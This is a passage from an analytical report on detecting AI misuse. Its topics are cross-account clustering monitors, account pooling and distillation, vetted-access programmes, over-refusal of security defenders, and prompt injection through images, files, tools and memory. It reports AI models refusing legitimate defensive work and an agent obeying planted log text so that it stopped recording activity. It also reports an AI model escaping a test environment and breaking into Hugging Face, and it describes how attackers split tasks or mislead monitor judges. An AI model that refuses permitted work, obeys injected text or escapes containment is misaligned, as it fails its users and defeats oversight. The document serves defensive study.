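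Let *e* be the new request's vector and *c*<sub>j</sub> the centre of cluster *j*. The system picks the cluster with the largest inner product ⟨*e*, *c*<sub>j</sub>⟩, which measures how similar the two vectors are. If the largest value falls below a set threshold, the system opens a new cluster instead.

The evidence test in step 5 has two parts. The *k* highest scores in the cluster must add up to more than a threshold, and at least *k* entries must each exceed a minimum score. Suppose *k* is 4, the minimum is 0.4 and the threshold for the sum is 2. If four accounts each send a request that scores 0.55, a monitor that blocks requests above 0.9 would allow all four, but the judge reads them because their scores add up to 2.2. One request at 0.95 and three at 0.1 would fail the test, because only one exceeds the minimum.

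The judge is instructed to treat similar suspicious steps in different sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one session. It is also instructed not to refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities or security competitions.

The clusters make this fast enough for live traffic. If the system had stored a million conversations in 5,000 clusters, it would compare each new request with the 5,000 centres instead of all million conversations. Regrouping everything from scratch would mean comparing about 500 billion pairs. In Brown and colleagues' tests, about 99% of requests took hardly longer than with the standard monitor, and the rest had to wait for the judge.

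### How many attacks the monitor catches

Brown and colleagues hid their attacks in simulated traffic, mostly records of AI agents doing programming and web tasks. Both monitors used the same small language model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the shared memory.

| Benign traffic | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
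| 10 times the attack traffic | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

Clustering raised recall from 55% to 65.8% in the like-for-like comparison, which is a useful gain. The standard monitor's 55% is much higher than the 20% it managed in the earlier test. Those two figures come from separate experiments, and Brown and colleagues don't reconcile them, so the 20% is not a valid baseline for measuring the gain from clustering.

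At a looser setting with 100 times as much benign traffic, the clustering monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and wrongly refused requests in 4.30% of benign conversations. To catch as many campaigns, the standard monitor wrongly refused requests in 9.01% of benign conversations. Clustering also cut one measure of detection delay from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Some of that reduction comes from missing fewer attacks, because a missed attack counts as a delay of the attack's full length.

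Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The table shows recall falling but no clear narrowing. The gap is about 11 percentage points at 100 times, compared with 6 to 12 at 10 times, and the false-positive rates differ. A narrowing would still make sense, because more benign traffic puts more innocent lookalikes in each cluster, making the attacker's pieces harder for the judge to spot.

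### False flags at realistic base rates

The larger test had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, so a false-positive rate of 1.47% means about 400 false flags. The number of true flags is less certain because recall is measured over whole campaigns. If campaigns were equally long and the monitor flagged every conversation in each one it caught, there would be about 179 true flags, or 2.2 false flags for each true one.

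That is the best case. If the 272 conversations belonged to 50 campaigns, as the description of the test suggests, the monitor caught about 33 campaigns and interrupted 12 legitimate conversations for each one it caught.

Real attacks are much rarer than one conversation in 100. The next table keeps the same error rates and changes only the share of harmful traffic.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | False flags per true flag, at best |
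|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 223 |
| 100,000 | 2,234 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because recall would probably keep falling as traffic grew.

The experiment may overstate the problem in one respect. Its policy banned all competition-style security puzzles, and the judge's instructions include a warning that it can block legitimate defensive work. But the benign traffic seems to have included few people who do such work, so a provider with many security professionals as customers could see more errors than occurred in the test.

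A provider could use the clusters to guide human investigators instead of refusing requests automatically. A reviewer who saw that several hundred similar conversations all came from a university course might clear the whole cluster at once. This would spare honest users from mistaken refusals but give up much of the speed that Brown and colleagues designed the monitor to provide.

### Two months of attacks by people who knew the design

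Brown and colleagues then had six red-teamers attack successive versions of the monitor for two months to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers knew how the monitor worked, could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and could open new sessions or wipe its memory. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities.

Their attacks were of four kinds. Some planted text to mislead the judge, such as forged approvals. Some split a task within one conversation, and others spread it over several accounts. The rest were jailbreaks that presented the work as ordinary programming.

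The red-teamers exposed two faults. First, superficial changes of vocabulary could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the judge's review. The designers responded by matching each request to a group of related clusters instead of one. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false flags. The designers now remove duplicates and show the judge only the most suspicious entries.

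The monitor caught attempts to mislead the judge in 528 of 644 sessions (82%), and it caught all 29 attacks that were split within one conversation. With only 29 cases, the true detection rate for split attacks could still be about 90%. Attempts to mislead the judge are a particular concern for a cross-account monitor because it reads text from several users at once, so text planted by one user could affect the decision about another.

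The monitor also unexpectedly helped catch ordinary jailbreaks. An attacker whose jailbreak fails usually changes it a little and tries again, perhaps from a new account. The variants resemble one another, so they tend to collect in the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first, then levelled off.

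Changing accounts therefore does not erase the evidence left by failed attempts, but an attacker whose method works the first time leaves no such evidence. The red-teamers may also have been easier to catch than real attackers, since six people working on a fixed set of tasks are bound to repeat themselves. Brown and colleagues say the monitor does not solve distributed misuse, because an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the pieces can still complete part of a task.

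### Pooled accounts in practice

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a growing supply of tools for using many accounts at once. Some register accounts automatically and bypass the checks meant to prevent it. Others combine accounts from several AI companies behind one access point, which can hide an individual user's traffic from safety monitoring. The report also describes software that disguises the user's device.

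According to Google, one group connected with China tried to automate the registration and cancellation of premium accounts. Another, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used tools that pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. These cases weaken the argument that opening new accounts takes a lot of work and money, since software can do much of the work and free trials can cover some of the cost.

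Google's report does not measure how often pooling accounts defeats a monitor. People also pool accounts to share costs and avoid usage limits, so a pool is not proof that someone is hiding a harmful task. Google recommends that AI companies learn to recognise the network infrastructure of pooling services. That would help them find the pools, but they would still have to work out what each user was doing.

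### The distillation campaigns

The largest published cases of account pooling involve distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing it covertly with Claude. Fortune (2026) reported the first accusation, against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) covered a second, against Alibaba. Anthropic made a much larger claim about Alibaba in its September report.

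| Accusation | Period of activity | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, three companies | Not stated | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June 2026, Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September 2026, Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their totals would count some activity twice. The 3,500 accounts were those in use at the peak, when they sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 each. Anthropic calls these accounts fraudulent. It also describes one pool of nearly 5,000, so 3,500 can't be the total for the whole campaign.

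These accounts were relatively easy to connect because their requests shared wording. Anthropic says that Alibaba's system added the same fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. This prompt allowed Anthropic to attribute the activity to a single coordinated effort, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). A split cyberattack might be harder to link, because its pieces might have no wording in common and there might be only a dozen of them.

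Although its accounts had been linked, the campaign continued from a second pool after a ban. Just Security describes the same pattern in the February cases, where new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. One proxy network in those cases ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can act against them all together, and it can require an identity check when it suspects resale.

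Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September claim, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development*. It also had not responded to a newspaper's questions about the June claim when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. That article quotes Tian Feng, who called such accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accuses in its September report.

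The day before Anthropic published its report, China's Commerce Ministry rejected a similar accusation by US security agencies. The ministry called the accusation groundless and described distillation as normal commercial practice, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*.

Whether the accounts were connected does not depend on whether distillation is legitimate, which is disputed. But the figures come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The US government has made the same general charge. Lawfare quotes a White House memo about "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", though the government may have relied partly on what the AI companies told it.

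### What linkage costs honest users

A cross-account monitor has to process everyone's requests to find the few that belong together. In Brown and colleagues' design, an honest user's conversation can be clustered with strangers' conversations, and the judge may refuse her request partly because of what they asked. She would have no way to know this, and the provider could not fully explain the refusal without revealing something about the other users.

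Payment and network signals intrude in a different way, because they can identify people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. One researcher described in Anthropic's September report used a privacy-focused email service and reached Claude through a rented server in the United States. Anthropic treated these steps as part of a pattern of concealment in work on dangerous bird flu viruses, but a journalist or dissident might take the same precautions.

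Investigators can also read the private data of people who never chose to use the monitored service. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 accounts. When Anthropic investigated, it found sensitive material from those customers, including an engineer's internal code and working login details. If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot was responsible for sending the data, but the investigation exposed that data to more people.

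Linking activity across accounts also depends on the provider retaining data. Some business customers use services with zero data retention, so the provider does not keep the content of their requests. Companies that handle medical or legal records have reason to want this. A per-request monitor can still check such traffic as it arrives, but a cross-account monitor has no stored content to compare later.

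The platform for life-science researchers that was running again within days of a ban had used such a service to hide content. Its users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires at least some data retention and evidence about the user's institution.

The case supports keeping some data, but not any particular amount. A provider could still form clusters if it deleted the text and kept only vectors and suspicion scores. However, the judge would then have no earlier conversations to read, so it could not check whether a suspicious cluster was an attack. A compromise would be to keep full text only for the highest-scoring requests, and only for a few weeks. This would have the same weakness against patient attackers as a buffer whose entries expire.

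### Pieces sent to different companies

Even a perfect cross-account monitor covers only one company's traffic. The pooling tools Google describes already combine accounts from several providers, and CyberScoop reports that the US agencies accuse Chinese companies of routing requests across different platforms. An attacker who sends half of a task to Claude and half to Gemini may leave too little evidence for either company to detect the misuse.

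Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to exchange information about distillation attempts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to make such exchanges easier because it believes antitrust rules, which restrict cooperation between competitors, discourage US companies from sharing information. The Trump administration also plans to share intelligence with the companies, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026).

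Anthropic also shared its findings on the dating-app network and the life-science platform with other AI companies. It had already identified both operations, so the other companies received a lead they could follow in their own records. This kind of sharing can't help when no company has enough evidence to open an investigation.

Companies could exchange the addresses of known proxy services without revealing much about what anyone asked. This would help them shut down pools of accounts more quickly, but it would not let them piece together a task split across different companies' models. To do that, they would have to compare the requests themselves, at least as vectors and scores. This would give competitors information about their customers, and the larger volume of honest traffic would produce more false matches.

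## Purpose and identity that the monitor cannot see

Some harms depend on facts that are not in the text of the requests, such as who is asking, whether they have permission and what they will do with the answer. Pooling requests across accounts, or even across companies, gives a monitor more text to read but does not supply these facts. If an honest user and a criminal sent identical requests for months, a monitor that read only their traffic could not tell them apart.

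A monitor may misclassify a harmless request because the conversation lacks the necessary context, or because it handles the available context badly. One way to distinguish these problems is to ask whether a careful expert could tell from the same material that the request was harmless. If so, a better classifier could be trained to recognize it too, but a better classifier would not help if the expert would first need information from outside the conversation.

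*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) shows how models can misread requests from people who defend computer systems. All the requests in the study came from legitimate defensive work, and an expert would know that someone removing malware has to mention malware. Yet security-sensitive words nearly tripled the likelihood of a refusal, regardless of the defensive context around them.

### Claims that anyone can make

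The study also examined requests in which users claimed to have permission, for example by saying they were on the defending team. Models refused 21.8% of these requests, and 13.7% when the researchers reworded them to remove the claim. Part of the drop may be chance, since models' answers vary. Still, defenders seem to have been refused less often when they didn't mention that they had permission, even though it was true.

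By contrast, IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* reports that a simple "I'm allowed to do this" was usually enough for the attackers whose logs Cisco Talos studied. The two studies covered different models and requests, which may explain the contrast. But in both cases the models gave too much weight to a claim that anyone can type.

An invented example shows how little a model can learn from a claim of permission. Suppose that one in 100 people who ask for help with a security test is an attacker, and that 80% of attackers and 50% of honest testers say they have permission. Among people who make the claim, about 1.6% are attackers. A model that refused them all would turn away about 62 honest testers for each attacker. If it trusted them all, it would help most of the attackers, and the rest would soon learn to claim permission too.

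### Permission to test a computer system

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to look for weaknesses in a clinic's booking website and confirm that they are real. This is routine work if the clinic hired the user, but may be a crime if it did not. The request and everything the agent does could be the same in both cases.

Only the clinic, or someone who can speak for it, can confirm whether the user has permission to test its website. A provider could ask the user to prove control of the site by placing a code on it, as companies that issue website security certificates often do. But an intruder who had already broken in could place the code, and a hired tester might be allowed to examine the site but be unable to change it. A signed letter would be more practical for the hired tester, but it is easy to forge, so the provider would have to contact the clinic using details it had found itself.

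Checking every test this way would be slow. Anthropic instead vets the organisation and makes it responsible for individual tests. A company that wants its own staff to attack its systems with Claude must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic then has someone to hold to account, but the monitor still can't tell whether a given target is approved. A provider could partly fix this by collecting a list of approved systems and having the monitor check the agent's targets against it.

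A tester who has permission may also misuse the results. One criminal linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted, according to Anthropic's September report. He could have shown a provider genuine evidence of legitimate security work.

### A grant application to alter a virus

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Anthropic classed it as gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Similar work could help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, or it could make the virus more dangerous.

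The application contained some of the relevant context. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. That worried Anthropic enough to investigate, even though the classifier had already blocked every exchange. The investigation led to the covert platform for life-science researchers described earlier, which served dozens of scientists with links to civilian and military institutions.

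None of this established what the research was for. Anthropic says it is not claiming that the scientists in its five biology cases intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company withheld their names partly because it was uncertain about their aims.

The institute's safety committee and the funding body could show whether the project had passed an ordinary review, but a state hiding a weapons programme would control those records too. Even the scientists might not know what their work was for. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. A virologist in such a programme could mislead the provider while answering every question honestly.

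Inspectors with long-term access to the laboratory might be able to determine the purpose of the work, but an AI company has no power to send them. It has to decide how much risk to accept without knowing the purpose. Given that uncertainty, blocking the application was reasonable, because a mistaken refusal would delay the scientists somewhat, while a mistaken answer could contribute to an outbreak. The same reasoning would also justify blocking a lot of legitimate virology.

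The chikungunya research continued after the ban, and Claude helped edit some of its written results, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains. A specialist might have recognised the project from either description, so this part of the problem may be misreading, which better training could reduce.

Anthropic sometimes relies on facts that are easier to establish than intent, such as location. When it found two researchers redesigning toxins, it banned them for using Claude from countries where it does not offer service. Its biology classifier had let most of their work through by design, because the projects had plausible medical uses. Location is weak evidence of purpose, though. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

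John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press in an article carried by Boston 25 News that companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. More accurate classifiers would not resolve his objection, because someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable in a vaccine project.

### Checking the user instead of the request

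Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users. In such a vetted-access programme, the provider checks a person or organisation once, then relaxes some safeguards for them. The check supplies context that the monitor lacks, though it usually establishes identity and occupation much better than purpose.

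Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on systems, developing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
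| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details. For the Red Team tier, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the Specialized tier together.

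An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also lists reasons for rejecting applicants, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to share its access. Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These criteria address what might happen after the model answers, which no classifier can observe.

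Approval leaves much of the monitoring in place. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent, and it leaves its biology safeguards unchanged. By default, participants must let Anthropic retain their data and let its staff review automated flags. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work, so Anthropic may have the least evidence about some of the accounts with the loosest safeguards.

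OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The top tiers gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled programs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that users could move up a tier by giving further proof that they were defenders.

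For biology, OpenAI vets institutions more than individuals. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to prove its identity and describe research that fits its mission. An approved organisation may use OpenAI's mainline models only for the activities in its application. It must also put someone in charge of insider threats and report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

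OpenAI reserves its specialised biology models for a separate programme with two tiers. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday tasks, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and a Research tier with more advanced models and less strict monitoring. OpenAI reduces monitoring as it becomes more confident in an organisation. This is convenient for established laboratories, but a mistake in vetting does more damage at the Research tier, because the model is stronger and the monitoring is lighter.

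Anthropic's equivalent for biology is less developed. The company is working with the US government on life scientists' access to its Mythos-class models, and its *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the first participants had enrolled.

### Restricting a whole subject

A provider that cannot tell honest users from dishonest ones can restrict a subject for everyone outside its vetted programmes. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled misusers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

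Anthropic relaxed the restriction in August by rewriting the rules behind its classifier and retraining it. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that Fable 5 continued to pass work on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, a model from a less powerful class. Passing a question to a weaker model is milder than refusing it, because an honest scientist still gets some help. It also gives a misuser less help than the best model could.

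One of Anthropic's biology cases suggests that this can work. The bird flu researcher who reached Claude through a rented US server spent weeks using it to plan experiments. Safeguards on stronger models blocked the subject, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The estimate is the company's own, but the restriction apparently limited the benefit without anyone having to determine the researcher's intent.

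### Stolen and rented verified accounts

Once a provider trusts verified accounts, a misuser has a reason to obtain one. Criminals have already used stolen API keys and pooled accounts, and a verified account would be more valuable because it gives access to more. Ordinary registration is a weak barrier. Within weeks of the ban, the operator of the covert biology platform was developing it through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

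Among other protections against theft, Anthropic's programme requires organisations in the Defense tier to replace API keys at least every seven days, and bans them from using long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. Under the seven-day rule, the criminals who used a stolen key to attack other organisations for about three weeks would have lost it within a week, unless they could also steal its replacement.

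Renting is harder to prevent because the account's real owner can pass every identity check, log in from his usual computer and hand the answers to a paying customer. Limits on the number of users make large-scale resale harder. Anthropic requires separate approval before a security firm uses its access for clients, and clients of an approved managed service receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI forbids customers from sharing credentials. Its 24-hour reporting rule should help when an employee misuses access, but a company that secretly rents out its own account will not report itself.

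Verification can also make it harder to notice when someone has stolen an account. Suppose 70% of a thief's requests look like attacks. If only 0.1% of the owner's requests do, as on an ordinary account, the thief's rate is 700 times the owner's. If 60% of the owner's requests do, as on a penetration tester's account, the thief's rate is only about 1.2 times the owner's. The monitor then has to look for changes in the account's behaviour, such as new working hours or targets. The owner's application for verification helps because it records what the account is meant to be used for. For example, requests to examine a foreign ministry's network would stand out on an account registered to a hospital security team.

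### The burden on legitimate professionals

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* is named for the friction defenders face when safeguards block legitimate security work. Its main example comes from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked a commercial model to help analyse the evidence, but the model refused. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Talos says the switch delayed the company's response.

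*When guardrails go wrong* gives a similar account and adds that the switch let Hugging Face analyse its logs without sending sensitive data and credentials to another company. Neither account gives the length of the delay, so the case is better evidence that such refusals happen than of how much harm they do.

The refusal seems to have come mostly from misreading the request. Logs of an attack contain the attacker's commands, but asking for an explanation of the attack is different from asking how to repeat it. Missing context also played a part, since an attacker might submit the same logs to find out why his attack failed. Advance verification could have supplied that context. Even Anthropic's fastest verification target, two days, is too slow for a company already under attack, so defenders have to enrol before they need help.

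Talos argues that refusals slow down defenders but not attackers. Its own study of attackers' logs contradicts this, since refusals slowed some attackers too. Refusals may still hinder defenders more, because defenders often have less time and more rules about which models they may use.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* provides the best measurements of that penalty. The most safety-focused model refused about one in five legitimate requests, and refusal rates were highest for the tasks most important to responding to an attack. If an investigation needed 10 requests and each had an independent 20% chance of refusal, the defender would have an 89% chance of at least one refusal. Rewording might get past some of these refusals, but it would take time during an emergency.

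Comparable figures for biologists are hard to find. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. An 85% reduction could be a fall from 20% of questions to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%, and the figure doesn't show how many of the earlier interventions were mistakes. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, but doesn't measure the problem.

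Vetting shifts some of this burden but doesn't remove it. Even skilled independent researchers can't join Anthropic's Red Team tier, and a new testing firm may have to wait a year to qualify. Anthropic warns the users it admits that they may still be blocked by mistake. Verification establishes who these users are, but a classifier that mistakes malware analysis for an attack also has to learn to distinguish the two.

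## Harmful content in images, files, retrieved documents and tool outputs

Checking a user's identity does not help if the monitor never reads the harmful part of the request. Harmful content can arrive in the images, recordings and files that models now accept, or in the web pages, emails and tool results that AI agents also read.

Sometimes a misuser puts his own harmful request in a channel that the monitor reads poorly. His victims are usually outside the conversation, such as the people he plans to defraud. In prompt injection, a third-party attacker plants instructions in content that someone else's agent will read. The victim is usually the agent's user, who asked for something ordinary.

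| | Misuser's own request | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | A harmful result | Ordinary help |
| Who wrote the harmful text | The user | Someone who controls a page, email, file or tool |
| What the provider should do | Refuse, and investigate the account | Ignore the planted text and finish the user's task |

When an uploaded file contains harmful instructions, a provider can't always tell whether the user wrote them or never noticed them. It could therefore ban the victim of an attack by mistake.

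Both attacks can get past a monitor because the model reads content that the monitor doesn't, or reads the same content in a different form.

### A monitor that receives nothing

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in guards, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach a model. They sent each guard 100 plainly worded harmful requests, once as typed text and once as images of the same words.

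| Guard | Blocked as text | Blocked as images |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (reads text only) | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (reads text only) | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (reads text and images) | 99 | 99 |

The text-only guards also let through all 200 benign requests that arrived as images. They cannot receive images, so they passed the requests without assessing the images, and training them on more examples of harmful text would not have helped.

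A gap like this does not always lead to a harmful answer, since the model may refuse on its own. On one model that seldom refused, attacks through images succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, 59% and 61% with the text-only guards, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. Another model, running with a text-only guard, refused 91 of 100 image requests itself, and the guard blocked none. A provider that looked only at total refusals would have thought the guard was working, so providers need to count the monitor's own blocks separately for each channel. These experiments used small open-weight models, and they don't show how well commercial providers monitor images.

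### Images and audio

The simplest way to monitor images and recordings is to extract the words from the image or transcribe the speech, then run the provider's existing text monitor on the result. This loses everything that isn't words, and any transcription errors end up in the text the monitor checks.

A monitor can also read images directly, but a provider can't assume that a guard judges images well just because it accepts them. *SingGuard* (2026) compares guards on images alone, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.0025 on images of weapons and 0.1875 on violence, while GuardReasoner-VL scored 0.84 on a broad set of unsafe images. Some of the difference may come from what each guard's developers meant by "unsafe", since a guard built to flag harmful requests might not flag a photograph of a gun. The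 paper also introduces a competing guard, which gives its authors a reason to stress the others' failures.

Text and an image can each be harmless alone but harmful together, as when a user attaches a photograph of a stranger and asks, "Where does she live?" Separate monitors for text and images would miss this, so one monitor has to read both together. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tests guards on text, images, audio, video and combinations of them, including risks that arise only from the combination. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a single guard that covers all four media.

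### Uploaded files

Other software usually extracts a file's text before the model receives it, and the extracted text can include words a person would not see on the page. The monitor should read this same text. If it extracts the text separately with different software, its version could leave out the harmful part.

Long documents are also hard to monitor. A 300-page document at 500 tokens per page has 150,000 tokens, so a monitor that read only the first 10,000 would cover about 7% of it. The provider could check every part of the document separately, but this would cost more and could miss a connection between distant pages.

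### Retrieved pages and tool results

Anyone who publishes a web page can put instructions on it for the AI agents that visit, which is known as prompt injection. Google searched saved copies of public web pages for such instructions and at first found an overwhelming number of false positives. Most came from research papers, educational posts and security articles that quoted injections to discuss them. Gemini and human reviewers removed the false positives, according to SecurityWeek. The remaining injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine optimisation and some malicious attempts.

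A monitor that reacts to suspicious wording would interrupt an agent whose user was only researching computer security. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes NotInject, a test set for this problem made up of benign prompts containing words that often appear in prompt injections.

Tools can carry planted text in their results and in the descriptions agents read to learn how to use them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study by the security company Ox Security, which examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. The company found injections or deceptive tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged, which connect agents to outside tools, and in 26% of the agent skills it flagged, which are packages of instructions for particular jobs. Because these percentages cover only flagged components,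 they do not show how common the problem is among all tools.

Ox also found that 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, where customers cannot verify the code. Approving such a tool once gives little protection because the publisher could change it later, so the monitor has to check the tool's descriptions and results each time the agent uses it.

In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point describes an attack on a company that used AI agents to search its security logs. Attackers planted text in the web traffic that the logs recorded, and an agent followed it and temporarily stopped logging their activity. This is one vendor's anecdote, but it illustrates why checking the content an agent reads may be harder than watching what the agent does. A monitor checking the content would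 have had to find one sentence among a huge number of log entries, while a monitor watching the agent would only have had to notice that an agent assigned to look for attacks had stopped recording activity.

### Stored memory

Some assistants save notes from one conversation to use in later ones. If planted text gets into those notes, the assistant may act on it weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* says this technique has so far appeared mainly in security researchers' demonstrations and attackers are not yet using it widely. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, includes poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that research teams demonstrated within ten days in July.

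A monitor that reads only the current conversation might find the planted note but could not trace its origin. To cover this channel, the provider has to check what the assistant saves, record the source of each note, and still treat a note from an outside web page as untrusted when the assistant recalls it.

### Judging what the agent does

A prompt injection does no harm until the agent acts on it, whichever channel it came through, so Pramod and colleagues argue that monitors should judge the agent's actions. They tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts, of which 2,828 involved prompt injection. Most of the others involved either harmful tasks that a user had split into pieces or benign tasks for comparison.

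The injection transcripts began as recordings from AgentDojo, a public test in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and encounter planted text meant to redirect them. AgentDojo scores whether the agent carried out the attacker's task and does not include a monitor. Pramod and colleagues cut each recording around the point where the planted text reached the agent, then had a language model, Gemma 4, write different endings. The agent obeyed the planted text in 1,881 transcripts, and in 947 it ignored the text and finished the user's task.

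The table gives results for four monitors that also used Gemma 4. The last two columns show how often the first flag came at a useful time, with false positives on at most 10% of benign transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | AUC, split tasks | AUC, injection | Timely flags, split tasks | Timely flags, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 0.904 | 0.921 | 33% | 62% |
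| The intent of all the tasks so far | 0.960 | 0.521 | 17% | None possible |
| The agent's latest action, in context | 0.952 | 0.985 | 43% | 95% |
| Suspicious quotations that another model call picks out | 0.953 | 0.990 | 50% | 90% |

The benign injection transcripts also contain the planted text, so the monitor that judged intent gave 63% of them the highest possible suspicion score. No threshold could therefore bring its false-positive rate below 63%. The monitors that judged the agent's action in context avoided this problem because the agent behaved differently in the two groups.

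Guards designed for ordinary harmful content also did worse on injection. Llama Guard 4's AUC fell from about 0.92 on split tasks to 0.80, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.90 to 0.63. Their lists of prohibited content have no category for an agent that obeys someone other than its user.

A monitor needs a capable model to judge actions well. With Qwen3.5 models, the monitor that judged the latest action had an AUC of 0.98 on injection at 27 billion parameters but only 0.81 at 2 billion. A provider that chose a very small model to save money would lose much of the advantage.

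### The harm window

A timely flag in the table is one that falls inside the harm window. Pramod and colleagues define the window using two points in a transcript. *E* is the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful, and *O*<sub>exec</sub> is the point at which it carries out the final goal. If *t* is the position of the monitor's first flag, the flag counts as timely when

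*E* ≤ *t* ≤ *O*<sub>exec</sub>.

In the earlier phishing example, the agent drafted the email 11 messages before the window began. The draft does not count because an unsent email has not harmed anyone.

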